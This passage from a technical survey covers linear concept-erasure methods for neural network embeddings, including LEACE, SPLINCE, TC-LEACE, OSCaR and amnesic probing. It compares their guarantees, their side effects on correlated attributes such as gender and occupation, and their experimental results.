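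Park and colleagues also choose a geometry in which causally separable concepts are at right angles. They estimate it from the inverse covariance matrix of the output vectors, counting each word in the vocabulary once, however common it is. They assume that learning that a randomly chosen word is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman, and they note that this may not hold for words sampled from natural text. LEACE also uses an inverse covariance matrix, but computes it from the embeddings of actual texts, so the matrix reflects any association between gender and occupation in those texts.

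*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the approach works only for binary concepts that a pair of single-token words can express, which excludes truthfulness, for example. A pair can also differ in more than one concept, so the direction may not isolate the intended one. Park and colleagues reported that separable concepts were close to orthogonal in LLaMA-2 7B, a 2023 model. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. If so, orthogonality is weak evidence that the geometry reflects meaning.

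Researchers still use the framework. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as a separate, causal line of work on linear representations. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies it to models that handle several languages, but uses a stricter definition, under which two concepts are causally separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. For example, changing "he" to "she" in a prompt may well make a model more likely to continue with "nurse". Gender and occupation would then be separable under Park and colleagues' definition but not under this one.

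### When the right edit leaves the label readable

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which deleting exactly the right direction fails the label test completely. The concept is whether a verb is singular or plural. The text contains only two verbs. "Walk" is always plural and accounts for 30% of uses, and "goes" is always singular and accounts for 70%. The embedding has one axis for number and another for the lemma, the dictionary form of the verb.

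Suppose an eraser deletes the number axis. The model can no longer tell "walk" from "walks". But the lemma axis still shows which verb is coming, and in this text "walk" is always plural and "go" always singular. The initial uncertainty about number is

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits,

and the lemma resolves all of it. The edited embedding therefore contains 0.88 bits of information about number, as much as before.

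To bring this to zero, the eraser would have to delete the lemma as well, and so everything. Linear guardedness would be just as destructive here, because it requires equal class means. If each verb has a single embedding, each class is one point, so "walk" and "goes" would have to get the same embedding.

Guerner and colleagues respond by changing the measure. They split each embedding X into X∥, the component an eraser deletes, and X⊥, the component it leaves. In real text the two are correlated. To break the correlation, they draw X∥ from one text and X⊥ from another, add them together, and let the language model predict the next word from the sum. In the example, this produces verbs that never occurred in the text:

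| | walks | walk | goes | go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Recombined components | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

After recombination, 70% of the uses of each lemma are singular, so the lemma no longer gives any information about number. Guerner and colleagues call the information measured this way counterfactual mutual information, written I_q. It is zero for the lemma axis and 0.88 bits for the number axis, so by this measure deleting the number axis erases number perfectly.

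### Four criteria and their results

With Z for the concept and Y for the next word, they set four criteria for a good split:

- **Erasure:** what remains contains no information about the concept, so I_q(Z; X⊥) is close to zero.
- **Encapsulation:** the deleted component contains all of it, so I_q(Z; X∥) is close to I_q(Z; X).
- **Containment:** once the concept is known, the deleted component reveals nothing more about the next word, so I_q(Y; X∥ | Z) is close to zero.
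- **Stability:** what remains keeps all the other information about the next word, so I_q(Y; X⊥ | Z) is close to I_q(Y; X | Z).

The first two criteria measure how completely the split isolates the concept, and the last two measure whether removing the concept also removes other information. Guerner and colleagues applied them to the single direction that LEACE finds for verb number in English and for the grammatical gender of adjectives in French. They converted each criterion to a ratio that should lie between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. The table also includes ordinary erasure, which uses the original correlated components.

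| | Number, GPT-2 large | Number, Llama 2 | Gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary erasure | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Erasure | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Encapsulation | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Containment | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Stability | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

In English, deleting one direction removed about three quarters of the information about grammatical number and left almost all other information about the next word intact. In French, 43% of the gender information remained, more than the 34% in the deleted component. Guerner and colleagues attribute this to the French model, which is smaller than the English ones and was trained on less data.

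They also tested whether the direction controls which verb form the model predicts. They took a text that called for a singular verb, replaced its component along the LEACE direction with components from plural texts, and checked whether the model now gave "walk" a higher probability than "walks". Both English models favored the intended form almost as often as they had favored the correct form before the replacement. The method failed in French, but it worked in English even though the deleted direction contained only about half the information about grammatical number.

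Guerner and colleagues used LEACE's direction because optimising their own measure requires too much computation, so these figures do not show how well the best possible direction would do. They could not tell whether the remaining information reflects correlated features or a nonlinear encoding of the concept. Their measure also relies on labels, since they defined number and gender by lists of word forms that a program had tagged. Recombination helps separate a concept from its correlates, but it cannot correct a label that misrepresents the concept.

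### Amnesic probing and Kumar's objection

Amnesic probing depends on the last step of the inference, because researchers who use it interpret a drop in performance after erasure as a sign that the model uses the property.

Kumar and colleagues object that erasing a concept can lower a model's performance even if the model never used it. In their experiments, INLP damaged task classifiers that had no reason to use the concept, and a researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that all of them relied on it.

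Better erasers answer part of this objection. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT in 2025 with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. They erased dependency labels (a word's grammatical role in its sentence) and both fine and coarse part-of-speech tags. The task was to identify a word that BERT could see, which it did with 94.1% accuracy before any edit. After each erasure, they repeated the test with the same number of random directions:

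| Edit | Dependency labels | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random, matched to INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random, matched to mean projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random, matched to LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, random deletions did more damage than INLP, so the INLP results are no evidence that BERT uses those properties. For dependency labels, INLP applied 779 projections to an embedding with only 768 dimensions. With mean projection and LEACE, erasing the property always did more damage than the random control.

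The size of the effect depends heavily on the eraser. In 2020, Elazar and colleagues found that erasing coarse tags with INLP caused a drop of 32 points. With LEACE, the drop is 4 points. Both results suggest that BERT uses something linked to part of speech, but an experimenter who treats the drop as a measure of reliance would get estimates that differ by a factor of eight.

The second control gives the erased labels back to the model and retrains its output layer. After mean projection or LEACE, accuracy rose to between 96.6% and 96.8% for all three properties, above the original 94.1%. After INLP, it reached only 87.1% for dependency labels. Full recovery shows that the labels are enough to make up for the damage, but Elazar and colleagues note that the edit may still have removed unrelated properties that the model can compensate for once it has the labels.

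### A false conclusion that passes both controls

The two-coordinate example shows how the controls can fail even with a perfect linear eraser. Suppose a frozen occupation classifier uses only x₁, the occupation coordinate, so gender has no effect on its decisions. The embedding also has several hundred coordinates unrelated to either attribute.

- LEACE lowers the classifier's accuracy from 97.7% to 66.0%.
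- Deleting one random direction barely changes it.
- Returning the true gender labels after LEACE and retraining brings accuracy back to 97.0%.

An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on gender. The random control shows that deleting a dimension does not by itself explain the loss. Returning the labels works because LEACE had turned x₁ into roughly W − 0.8Z, and anyone who knows Z can undo the subtraction. Neither control distinguishes a classifier that uses gender from one that uses a correlate of gender.

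One remedy is to fit the eraser on a sample in which the two attributes are unassociated. In the example, the covariance with gender then lies entirely along x₂, so LEACE deletes only x₂ and the classifier stays at 97.7%. This works for occupation because people can label it. For part of speech, an experimenter would have to know which correlates to balance. Elazar and colleagues mention a word's position in its sentence as one, and there may be many others.

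The kind of mistakes a model makes can be better evidence of what an edit removed than the overall drop in accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech for hidden words, BERT's accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Among 12,700 positions that called for a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times after it. We would expect these mistakes from a model that had lost information about grammatical categories. The loss of a correlated feature such as topic would explain them less naturally.

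If performance does not fall after a property is erased, the model may still use that property. Erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's final layer did not harm word prediction, but Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used the information.

### Deleting a concept or changing its value

Erasure may also put a model in a state that no input would produce. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) studied how BERT chooses between "lock" and "locks" in a sentence such as "the boy with the keys … the door". The verb should agree with the subject, "boy", rather than the nearer noun, "keys". They point out that no English noun lacks grammatical number, so no sentence corresponds to the embedding after number is erased. Replacing "boy" with "boys", by contrast, produces an ordinary sentence.

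They measured two qualities of each edit with separately trained probes. Completeness is how fully the edit changes the subject's number, and selectivity is how little it changes the other noun's number. To keep the probes from confusing the two, they trained them on sentences in which the two numbers were unassociated. Both measures run from 0 to 1:

| Edit to BERT's final layer | Completeness | Selectivity |
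|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| R-LACE | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each embedding to the opposite side of their decision boundaries instead of deleting the classifiers' directions. Canby and colleagues conclude that Kumar and colleagues' criticism applies mainly to deletion and that changing a concept's value is more reliable.

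The low completeness scores are hard to interpret, though. Perfect completeness for a deletion requires the probe to assign equal probability to singular and plural. A score of 0.33 means that it assigned about 83% to one of them on average, but not necessarily to the right one. The probe was not trained on erased embeddings, so its confidence may be an artefact. Canby and colleagues suggest this explanation. They also did not test LEACE.

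Guerner and colleagues compared the effects of erasing a concept with those of changing it in the text. They used CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change only one aspect, such as the food. The effect of that aspect is the difference between a sentiment classifier's predictions for the two versions. Erasing the aspect from the embeddings is meant to estimate the same effect.

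The figures below compare the directions of the estimated and true effects on five-level sentiment ratings. A score of 0 means the directions match, and 1 means they are unrelated.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| LEACE | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| LEACE direction, value replaced | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Best of the benchmark's earlier methods | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Replacing the component along LEACE's direction instead of deleting it gave a much better estimate for BERT but barely helped for GPT-2. Both models are small and date from 2018 and 2019, and the tests used only one type of text. Even so, the results are evidence against treating the effect of erasing a concept as the effect of changing it.

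### Which losses count as collateral

Much of the disagreement about erasure comes from differences in what people want it to achieve. In the nurse example, the original occupation coordinate and the score that survives linear guarding meet different aims:

| Aim | Occupation coordinate x₁ | Guarded score s |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men have the same average score | No, 0.8 and −0.8 | Yes, both 0 |
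| Changing only a person's gender leaves the score unchanged | Yes | No, it shifts by 1.6 |
| The score reveals nothing about gender to someone who knows the occupation | Yes | No, AUROC 0.96 |

Someone who wants the score to ignore gender when everything else stays fixed has no reason to remove x₁, so the drop in occupation accuracy is an unwanted side effect. But someone who wants women and men to receive equal scores on average has to remove x₁, because it gives women higher nurse scores. In that case, the purpose of the edit is to remove the part of occupation that correlates with gender, and linear guardedness is the right guarantee.

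The second aim makes most sense when the task label is itself suspect. Suppose a firm trains a classifier on its past hiring decisions, which favoured men. Having captained a women's chess team might then predict rejection. A feature that records this helps the classifier reproduce the old decisions, which the firm doesn't want. Guarding gender over the whole population removes the average difference in scores between men and women, and the firm doesn't have to list every way gender affected its decisions. A method that removed only the pronouns would leave most of those effects in place.

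Occupation in a biography is different because it is a fact about the person and doesn't depend on an employer's judgement. A firm searching for nurses would have little reason to want equal average scores if equalizing them makes female nurses look less like nurses than male nurses do.

Equal averages do not guarantee equal decisions for women and men, even where they are the right aim. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of fairness does not generally correspond to measures such as equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates. Kumar and colleagues recommend that people who want fair decisions impose the fairness condition on the predictions. An auditor can then compare the decisions for women and men without first determining which part of the embedding represents gender.

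## Erasers built to keep the correlated attribute

LEACE and SAL do not use occupation labels. An eraser that uses them can be designed to preserve information about occupation, but Proposition 1 still limits what it can achieve when gender and occupation are associated. SPLINCE keeps gender linearly guarded but allows scores to differ between women and men in the same occupation. TC-LEACE removes the average difference between women and men within each occupation but allows their overall averages to differ. Other methods give no exact guarantee about gender.

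### SPLINCE and its two constraints

Write t for Cov(X, W), just as c stands for Cov(X, Z). SPLINCE uses an affine edit whose matrix P satisfies

Pc = 0 and Pt = t.

The first constraint is linear guardedness. The second is that every coordinate's covariance with occupation stays the same. If there are only two occupations, this means the difference between their mean embeddings does not change. Holstege and colleagues proved that, of all the edits that meet both constraints, exactly one has the smallest mean squared change.

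Like LEACE, SPLINCE whitens the embeddings, projects them and undoes the whitening:

P = Σ^(1/2) V(UᵀV)⁻¹Uᵀ Σ^(−1/2).

The columns of U span the subspace at right angles to the whitened c. The columns of V span the range, which contains the whitened t and every direction at right angles to both whitened vectors. For binary Z and W, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [k·(x − E[X]) / k·c] c, where k = Σ⁻¹c − αΣ⁻¹t.

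The number α makes k·t zero. LEACE has the same formula with g = Σ⁻¹c, the weights of a least-squares gender probe, in place of k. SPLINCE therefore moves embeddings along the same line as LEACE, but it uses a gender score that does not co-vary with occupation to set how far each embedding moves.

In the two-coordinate example with a correlation of 0.8, c is (0.8, 1) and t is (1, 0.8). Only the score s = x₁ − 0.8x₂ remains after the deletion. LEACE turns each embedding into s × (0.79, −0.26), and SPLINCE turns it into s × (2.78, 2.22). The table shows the input that a frozen classifier using the first coordinate would receive.

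| Average of the first coordinate | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between nurses and surgeons | 2 | 0.57 | 2 |
| Female nurses | 1 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Male nurses | 1 | 1.43 | 5.0 |

SPLINCE restores the gap between occupations by stretching what is left, which also stretches the difference between female and male nurses.

Both constraints concern whole vectors. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* points out that preserving only the size of the covariance with W would be a weaker condition. An edit could then rotate the occupation signal without shortening it, and a frozen classifier's weights would no longer align with it.

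No matrix can satisfy both constraints if t is a multiple of c, because it would have to delete and preserve the same direction. With two occupations, c is the sum of the average within-occupation covariance and a multiple of t, so c and t are parallel when that average is zero or lies along t. This happens, for example, when the embedding contains only x₁, which co-varies with gender only through occupation.

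The edit also grows as c and t get closer in direction. In the example, they are 13 degrees apart, and SPLINCE's mean squared change is 9.7, compared with 2.0 for LEACE. The original embeddings have a total variance of only 2.5.

### Why refitting cancels the gain

SPLINCE has the same kernel as LEACE, so by the equivalence theorem of Holstege and colleagues its advantage disappears when someone refits an unpenalised linear classifier.

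To see why, let A and B be two projections with the same kernel. The difference between x and Ax lies in that kernel, so B sends it to zero, and Bx = BAx. A classifier with weights θ on the embeddings edited by B therefore gives the score

θ·Bx = θ·BAx = (Bᵀθ)·Ax.

The weights Bᵀθ give the same score on the embeddings edited by A. The argument also works in the other direction, so the same set of linear scores is available from both versions. If the training loss has a unique minimum, the two refitted classifiers make identical predictions.

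A penalty on large weights breaks the equivalence because the same score may need different weights on each version. In the example, the weights a classifier needs to obtain s are about a quarter as long after SPLINCE as after LEACE, which makes a penalty on squared weights 18 times smaller. With only one surviving score, weakening the penalty could cancel this advantage. With hundreds of dimensions, SPLINCE stretches the occupation signal relative to other features, so the penalty suppresses that signal less than it suppresses the other features.

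The size of this advantage depends on the penalty. When He and colleagues retrained mildly penalized linear classifiers on chest X-ray embeddings, the classifiers' AUROCs after SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009.

### SPLINCE in experiments

Holstege and colleagues tested penalised classifiers on two tasks in which they could control the association between W and Z. For Bias in Bios, W was whether the subject was a professor and Z was the subject's gender. They drew smaller training sets that varied in how strongly being a professor was associated with being male. They then fine-tuned BERT on each set, erased gender from its final embeddings and refitted a logistic regression, choosing the strength of the penalty on validation data.

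The second task was to detect toxic text in English, German and French, with language as the erased attribute. They used ME5, a multilingual embedding model, and varied the share of English texts that were toxic. They repeated the procedure three times for the biographies and five times for the toxicity task.

The test sets had no association between W and Z. Holstege and colleagues also reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of W and Z, such as female professors. As the association grew stronger, LEACE and SAL removed more of the covariance with the task, and SPLINCE beat them on both measures. By the equivalence theorem, this advantage must come from the penalty, not from SPLINCE keeping linear information that LEACE deleted.

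For language models, the final layer stays frozen and the theorem does not apply. Holstege and colleagues used WinoBias, whose prompts mention two professions and a pronoun and ask which profession the pronoun refers to. The erased label was whether the right answer matched the gender stereotype, and the protected label was the correct profession, one of 40. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than LEACE and SAL in two of three Llama models, with a particularly large gain on prompts that go against the stereotype. In their factual-gender experiment, SPLINCE kept 88% of the factual coefficient in Llama 3 8B, and LEACE kept 69%.

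Holstege and colleagues showed this stretching in 10,000 CelebA photographs, chosen so that 90% of smiling people wore glasses and 90% of people who weren't smiling did not. They used SPLINCE to erase smiling from the raw pixels while protecting information about glasses. It tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them. This exaggerates a visible difference to make up for glasses information lost elsewhere in the picture.

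SPLINCE sometimes fails when applied to the middle layers of a language model. Its formula preserves the covariance even if that requires a large change, and a large change can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Covariance with the task may also be the wrong thing to protect in a middle layer. Holstege and colleagues suggest protecting the directions the model uses there, which the same construction allows as long as they differ from the deleted ones. They have no theory that predicts when preserving covariance will work better than LEACE.

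SPLINCE also does not reduce conditional leakage. It keeps the occupation signal at its original size, so the covariance with gender within occupations must be large enough to cancel that signal.

### TC-LEACE and equality within each occupation

TC-LEACE sets a different target. Let c₁ be the covariance of the embedding with gender among nurses and c₀ the same covariance among surgeons. TC-LEACE removes both and lets the part that passes through occupation remain:

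r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Q′ Σ^(−1/2) (x − E[X]).

Here Q′ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of Σ^(−1/2)c₁ and Σ^(−1/2)c₀. TC-LEACE is LEACE with a pair of labels in place of Z. The first label is each nurse's deviation from the share of women among nurses, and zero for surgeons. The second is the same with the two professions swapped. TC-LEACE therefore makes the smallest mean squared change of any affine edit that sets both covariances to zero.

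On the data used for fitting, female and male nurses then have the same mean embedding, and so do female and male surgeons. The guarantee it abandons is global linear guardedness. If f₁ and f₀ are the shares of women among nurses and among surgeons, the edited embedding X′ satisfies

Cov(X′, Z) = (f₁ − f₀) Cov(X′, W).

The right-hand side is the covariance that would remain if the embedding depended on gender only through occupation.

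In the two-coordinate example, c₁ and c₀ are both (0, 0.36). TC-LEACE leaves x₁ unchanged and replaces x₂ with 0.64x₁, its best linear reconstruction from x₁. An occupation classifier that uses x₁ keeps its accuracy, and the AUROC for gender within an occupation falls to 0.5. Gender is still predictable overall through occupation.

An early eraser of this kind was a variant of INLP that trains each probe within one occupation, but it may delete hundreds of directions. With two occupations, TC-LEACE deletes at most two directions. Fitting TC-LEACE requires examples labeled with both gender and occupation, while SPLINCE could estimate its two covariances from separate samples. Once fitted, TC-LEACE applies the same map to every embedding, so new embeddings need no labels.

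*No Training Wheels* (2025) proposes a simpler correction for image classifiers. It computes the difference between the mean activations of majority and minority groups within a class and subtracts that vector while the model runs. This can make the classifier's decisions less biased, but subtracting the same vector from every embedding leaves the differences between embeddings unchanged, so a new probe at that layer could detect the attribute as well as before.

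### How TC-LEACE performed

He and colleagues compared TC-LEACE with LEACE on the chest X-rays, where W is a collapsed lung and Z is a chest tube. The figures are AUROCs for RAD-DINO embeddings of new patients.

| What the classifier predicts | Raw | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
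| Collapsed lung, patients without a tube, linear classifier | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

TC-LEACE reduced the linear classifier's loss from 0.176 to 0.042 and left conditional leakage about the same. The classifier could have recovered part of its performance by again using tubes as evidence of a collapsed lung, but this can't explain the whole recovery, since none of the patients in the third row had a tube.

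The last row would mislead an auditor who tested only the embedding. TC-LEACE appears to leak more in that test because it preserves the association between tubes and the diagnosis, which anyone who knows the diagnosis can already use to predict tubes.

Neither eraser gave much protection against neural networks. A logistic regression given the diagnosis also detected tubes slightly better after TC-LEACE, at 0.624 compared with 0.606. The increase came only from patients without a collapsed lung, for whom the eraser estimated a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 images with tubes.

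Fitting both erasers on the embeddings to be released removed this disadvantage. Among patients without a collapsed lung, logistic regression then reached 0.502 after TC-LEACE and 0.564 after LEACE. Among those with one, it reached 0.483 and 0.530. A neural network reached 0.655 after TC-LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE. To leak less than LEACE, TC-LEACE therefore needs either enough labelled examples in every combination of W and Z or labels for everything in the release. With 28 occupations, it would have to estimate up to 28 directions, some from small groups.

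The other two image models lost about three quarters less linear performance on the diagnosis with TC-LEACE than with LEACE, but their conditional AUROCs rose by 0.025 and 0.023. He and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a difference of up to 0.0785 on these X-rays, which was the noise level of the attack. They describe this as a margin for detecting leakage, so a rise within it does not show that the extra leakage is harmless.

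On the 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, the benefit was much smaller. He and colleagues found that the linear loss fell from 0.011–0.014 with LEACE to 0.004–0.007 with TC-LEACE on comparisons between people with different values of Z, where most of the damage from guardedness occurs. Nearly all of this gain came from the most strongly associated third of the pairs, for which the loss fell by about two thirds. In the least associated third, TC-LEACE was slightly worse, probably because it can delete two directions where LEACE deletes one.

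The CelebA result also failed the test He and colleagues had set in advance. For the four image models, the p-values for the reduction in loss were 0.014 to 0.039 before correction for 12 tests and 0.056 to 0.109 after, above the threshold of 0.05. The test averaged over all pairs, most of them weakly associated, so it gave little weight to the cases where theory predicts a benefit. The pattern across the thirds fits the theory, but He and colleagues had designated those comparisons as descriptive. Conditional leakage met its preset criterion and was 0.004 to 0.009 lower than with LEACE.

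### Methods that protect occupation without guarding gender

Some methods try to separate the directions of the two attributes without requiring zero covariance with Z. *OSCaR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020) rotates word embeddings until the gender and occupation directions are at right angles. It estimates the two directions from short word lists and changes embeddings only within the plane that the directions span. One direction stays fixed, the other turns, and words between them turn by intermediate amounts.

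The aim was to remove stereotypes while keeping valid gender information. Before any edit, a model assigned a 97% probability to the inference that if a matriarch sold a watch, a woman sold a watch. Deleting the gender direction lowered that probability to 16%.

Dev and colleagues measured both effects on GloVe, a set of word embeddings trained on web text. In the first test, a score of 0 means that occupation words have no overall stereotypical lean towards "he" or "she". The other tests use pairs of sentences. "A doctor bought a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "A woman bought a bagel", so the right answer for that pair is "neutral". "A lady bought a bagel" implies "A woman bought a bagel" and contradicts "A man bought a bagel".

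| Edit | Stereotype score | Neutral pairs | Implied pairs | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 29.6% | 96.7% | 88.8% |
| Gender direction deleted | 0.62 | 39.7% | 86.5% | 71.3% |
| INLP | 0.50 | 53.9% | 79.3% | 63.4% |
| OSCaR | 0.24 | 41.4% | 91.1% | 75.9% |

OSCaR kept more valid gender information than deletion or INLP, but INLP corrected more of the stereotyped answers. With RoBERTa, OSCaR raised the share of correct answers on neutral pairs from 32.1% to 58.8%, the best result of any method, without reducing valid gender information. In that experiment, further training after the edit could change all of the model's weights, so the result does not isolate the effect of the rotation.

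Making the directions perpendicular does not remove the association in the data, as *VERB* (2021) acknowledges in describing OSCaR. In the two-coordinate example, the gender and occupation directions are already perpendicular, so OSCaR would change nothing and gender would remain as readable as before.

Joint subspace estimation learns both attributes' directions from labelled examples. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) trained one logistic regression for Z and another for W at the same time, constraining their weight vectors to be perpendicular. This makes the gender classifier less likely to rely on occupation features, because the occupation classifier uses them too.

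The algorithm has two nested loops. The inner loop finds occupation directions and temporarily removes them until it finds no more. The outer loop finds a gender direction in what remains, records it, deletes it and starts again. Statistical tests determine which attribute a direction belongs to and when to stop. The final edit uses orthogonal projection to delete only the gender directions.

In the two-coordinate example, the joint training would recover x₂ for gender and x₁ for occupation, because tilting the directions to help one classifier would hurt the other more. The method would delete x₂ and leave gender predictable from x₁. If the two features are not perpendicular, the method's perpendicular directions can only approximate them, so deleting one may leave some gender information or remove some occupation information. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues argue that embeddings have enough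 dimensions for perpendicular subspaces that still predict both labels well. On two image datasets and MultiNLI, they found that their method separated the attributes better than existing erasers did.

### Balancing the data first

A user can also fit an ordinary eraser to balanced data, resampling or reweighting the examples until women make up the same share of every occupation. The mean of Z is then the same for every occupation, which removes the part of Cov(X, Z) that passes through occupation. The part within occupations remains, and if women make up half of each occupation, it equals a quarter of the average difference between women's and men's mean embeddings within occupations.

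When the difference between women and men points in one direction among nurses and another among surgeons, LEACE fitted on balanced data removes only the average of the two differences, while TC-LEACE removes both. If the differences are equal and opposite, their average is zero, so LEACE fitted on balanced data removes neither.

The guarantee also applies only to the balanced data. Among a firm's actual applicants, women will still have higher average nurse scores than men if a larger share of the women are nurses.

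Balancing reduces the effective sample size. Of the 1,000 people in the example, only 50 are male nurses and 50 are female surgeons, so cutting every group to 50 leaves 200 people. Reweighting all 1,000 gives an estimate of a mean about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted people. Either way, the eraser's estimate of the direction becomes noisier, so more of the attribute will be detectable in new data.

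A user can balance attributes without labelling them by writing a counterfactual copy of each text. For biographies, an editor swaps the gendered words in each copy and reverses its gender label. Each occupation then contains equal numbers of women and men, as does each specialism or writing style that the swap leaves unchanged. The covariance with gender becomes a quarter of the average change in the embedding when the text goes from its male to its female version. LEACE fitted on these pairs removes that average change and preserves attributes that merely accompany gender in the original data, but it also leaves any sign of gender that the editor did not change.

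An even simpler approach is to delete the gendered words. The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that removing pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies was enough to train an unbiased classifier on a small language model's embeddings. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that a model could still predict gender better than chance from biographies with these words removed. Both results can be true, because an occupation classifier doesn't have to use all the gender information in its input.

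The table compares these options when gender and occupation are associated. The guarantees all hold exactly only on the data used to fit the eraser.

| Method | Labels needed | Guarantee for Z | What happens to W | Leakage that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Z | Equal means over the whole population | Loses linear information along Cov(X, Z) | Nonlinear and conditional |
| SPLINCE | Z and W | Equal means over the whole population | Covariance preserved, but no gain over LEACE after an unpenalised refit | Nonlinear and conditional |
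| TC-LEACE | Z and W on the same examples | Equal means within each value of W | Mostly preserved | Imputation through W, and nonlinear leakage |
| OSCaR | Word lists for Z and W | None | Mostly preserved | Z stays readable |
| Joint subspace estimation | Z and W on the same examples | None | Preserved if the two subspaces are perpendicular | Imputation through W, nonlinear leakage and any directions missed |
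| LEACE on balanced data | Z and W on the same examples | Equal means in the balanced data | Mostly preserved | Imputation through W, nonlinear leakage and differences that cancel across values of W |
| LEACE on counterfactual pairs | Z and an edited copy of each text | Equal means in the paired data | Mostly preserved, as are unlabelled correlates | Nonlinear leakage and every sign of Z that the edit left unchanged |
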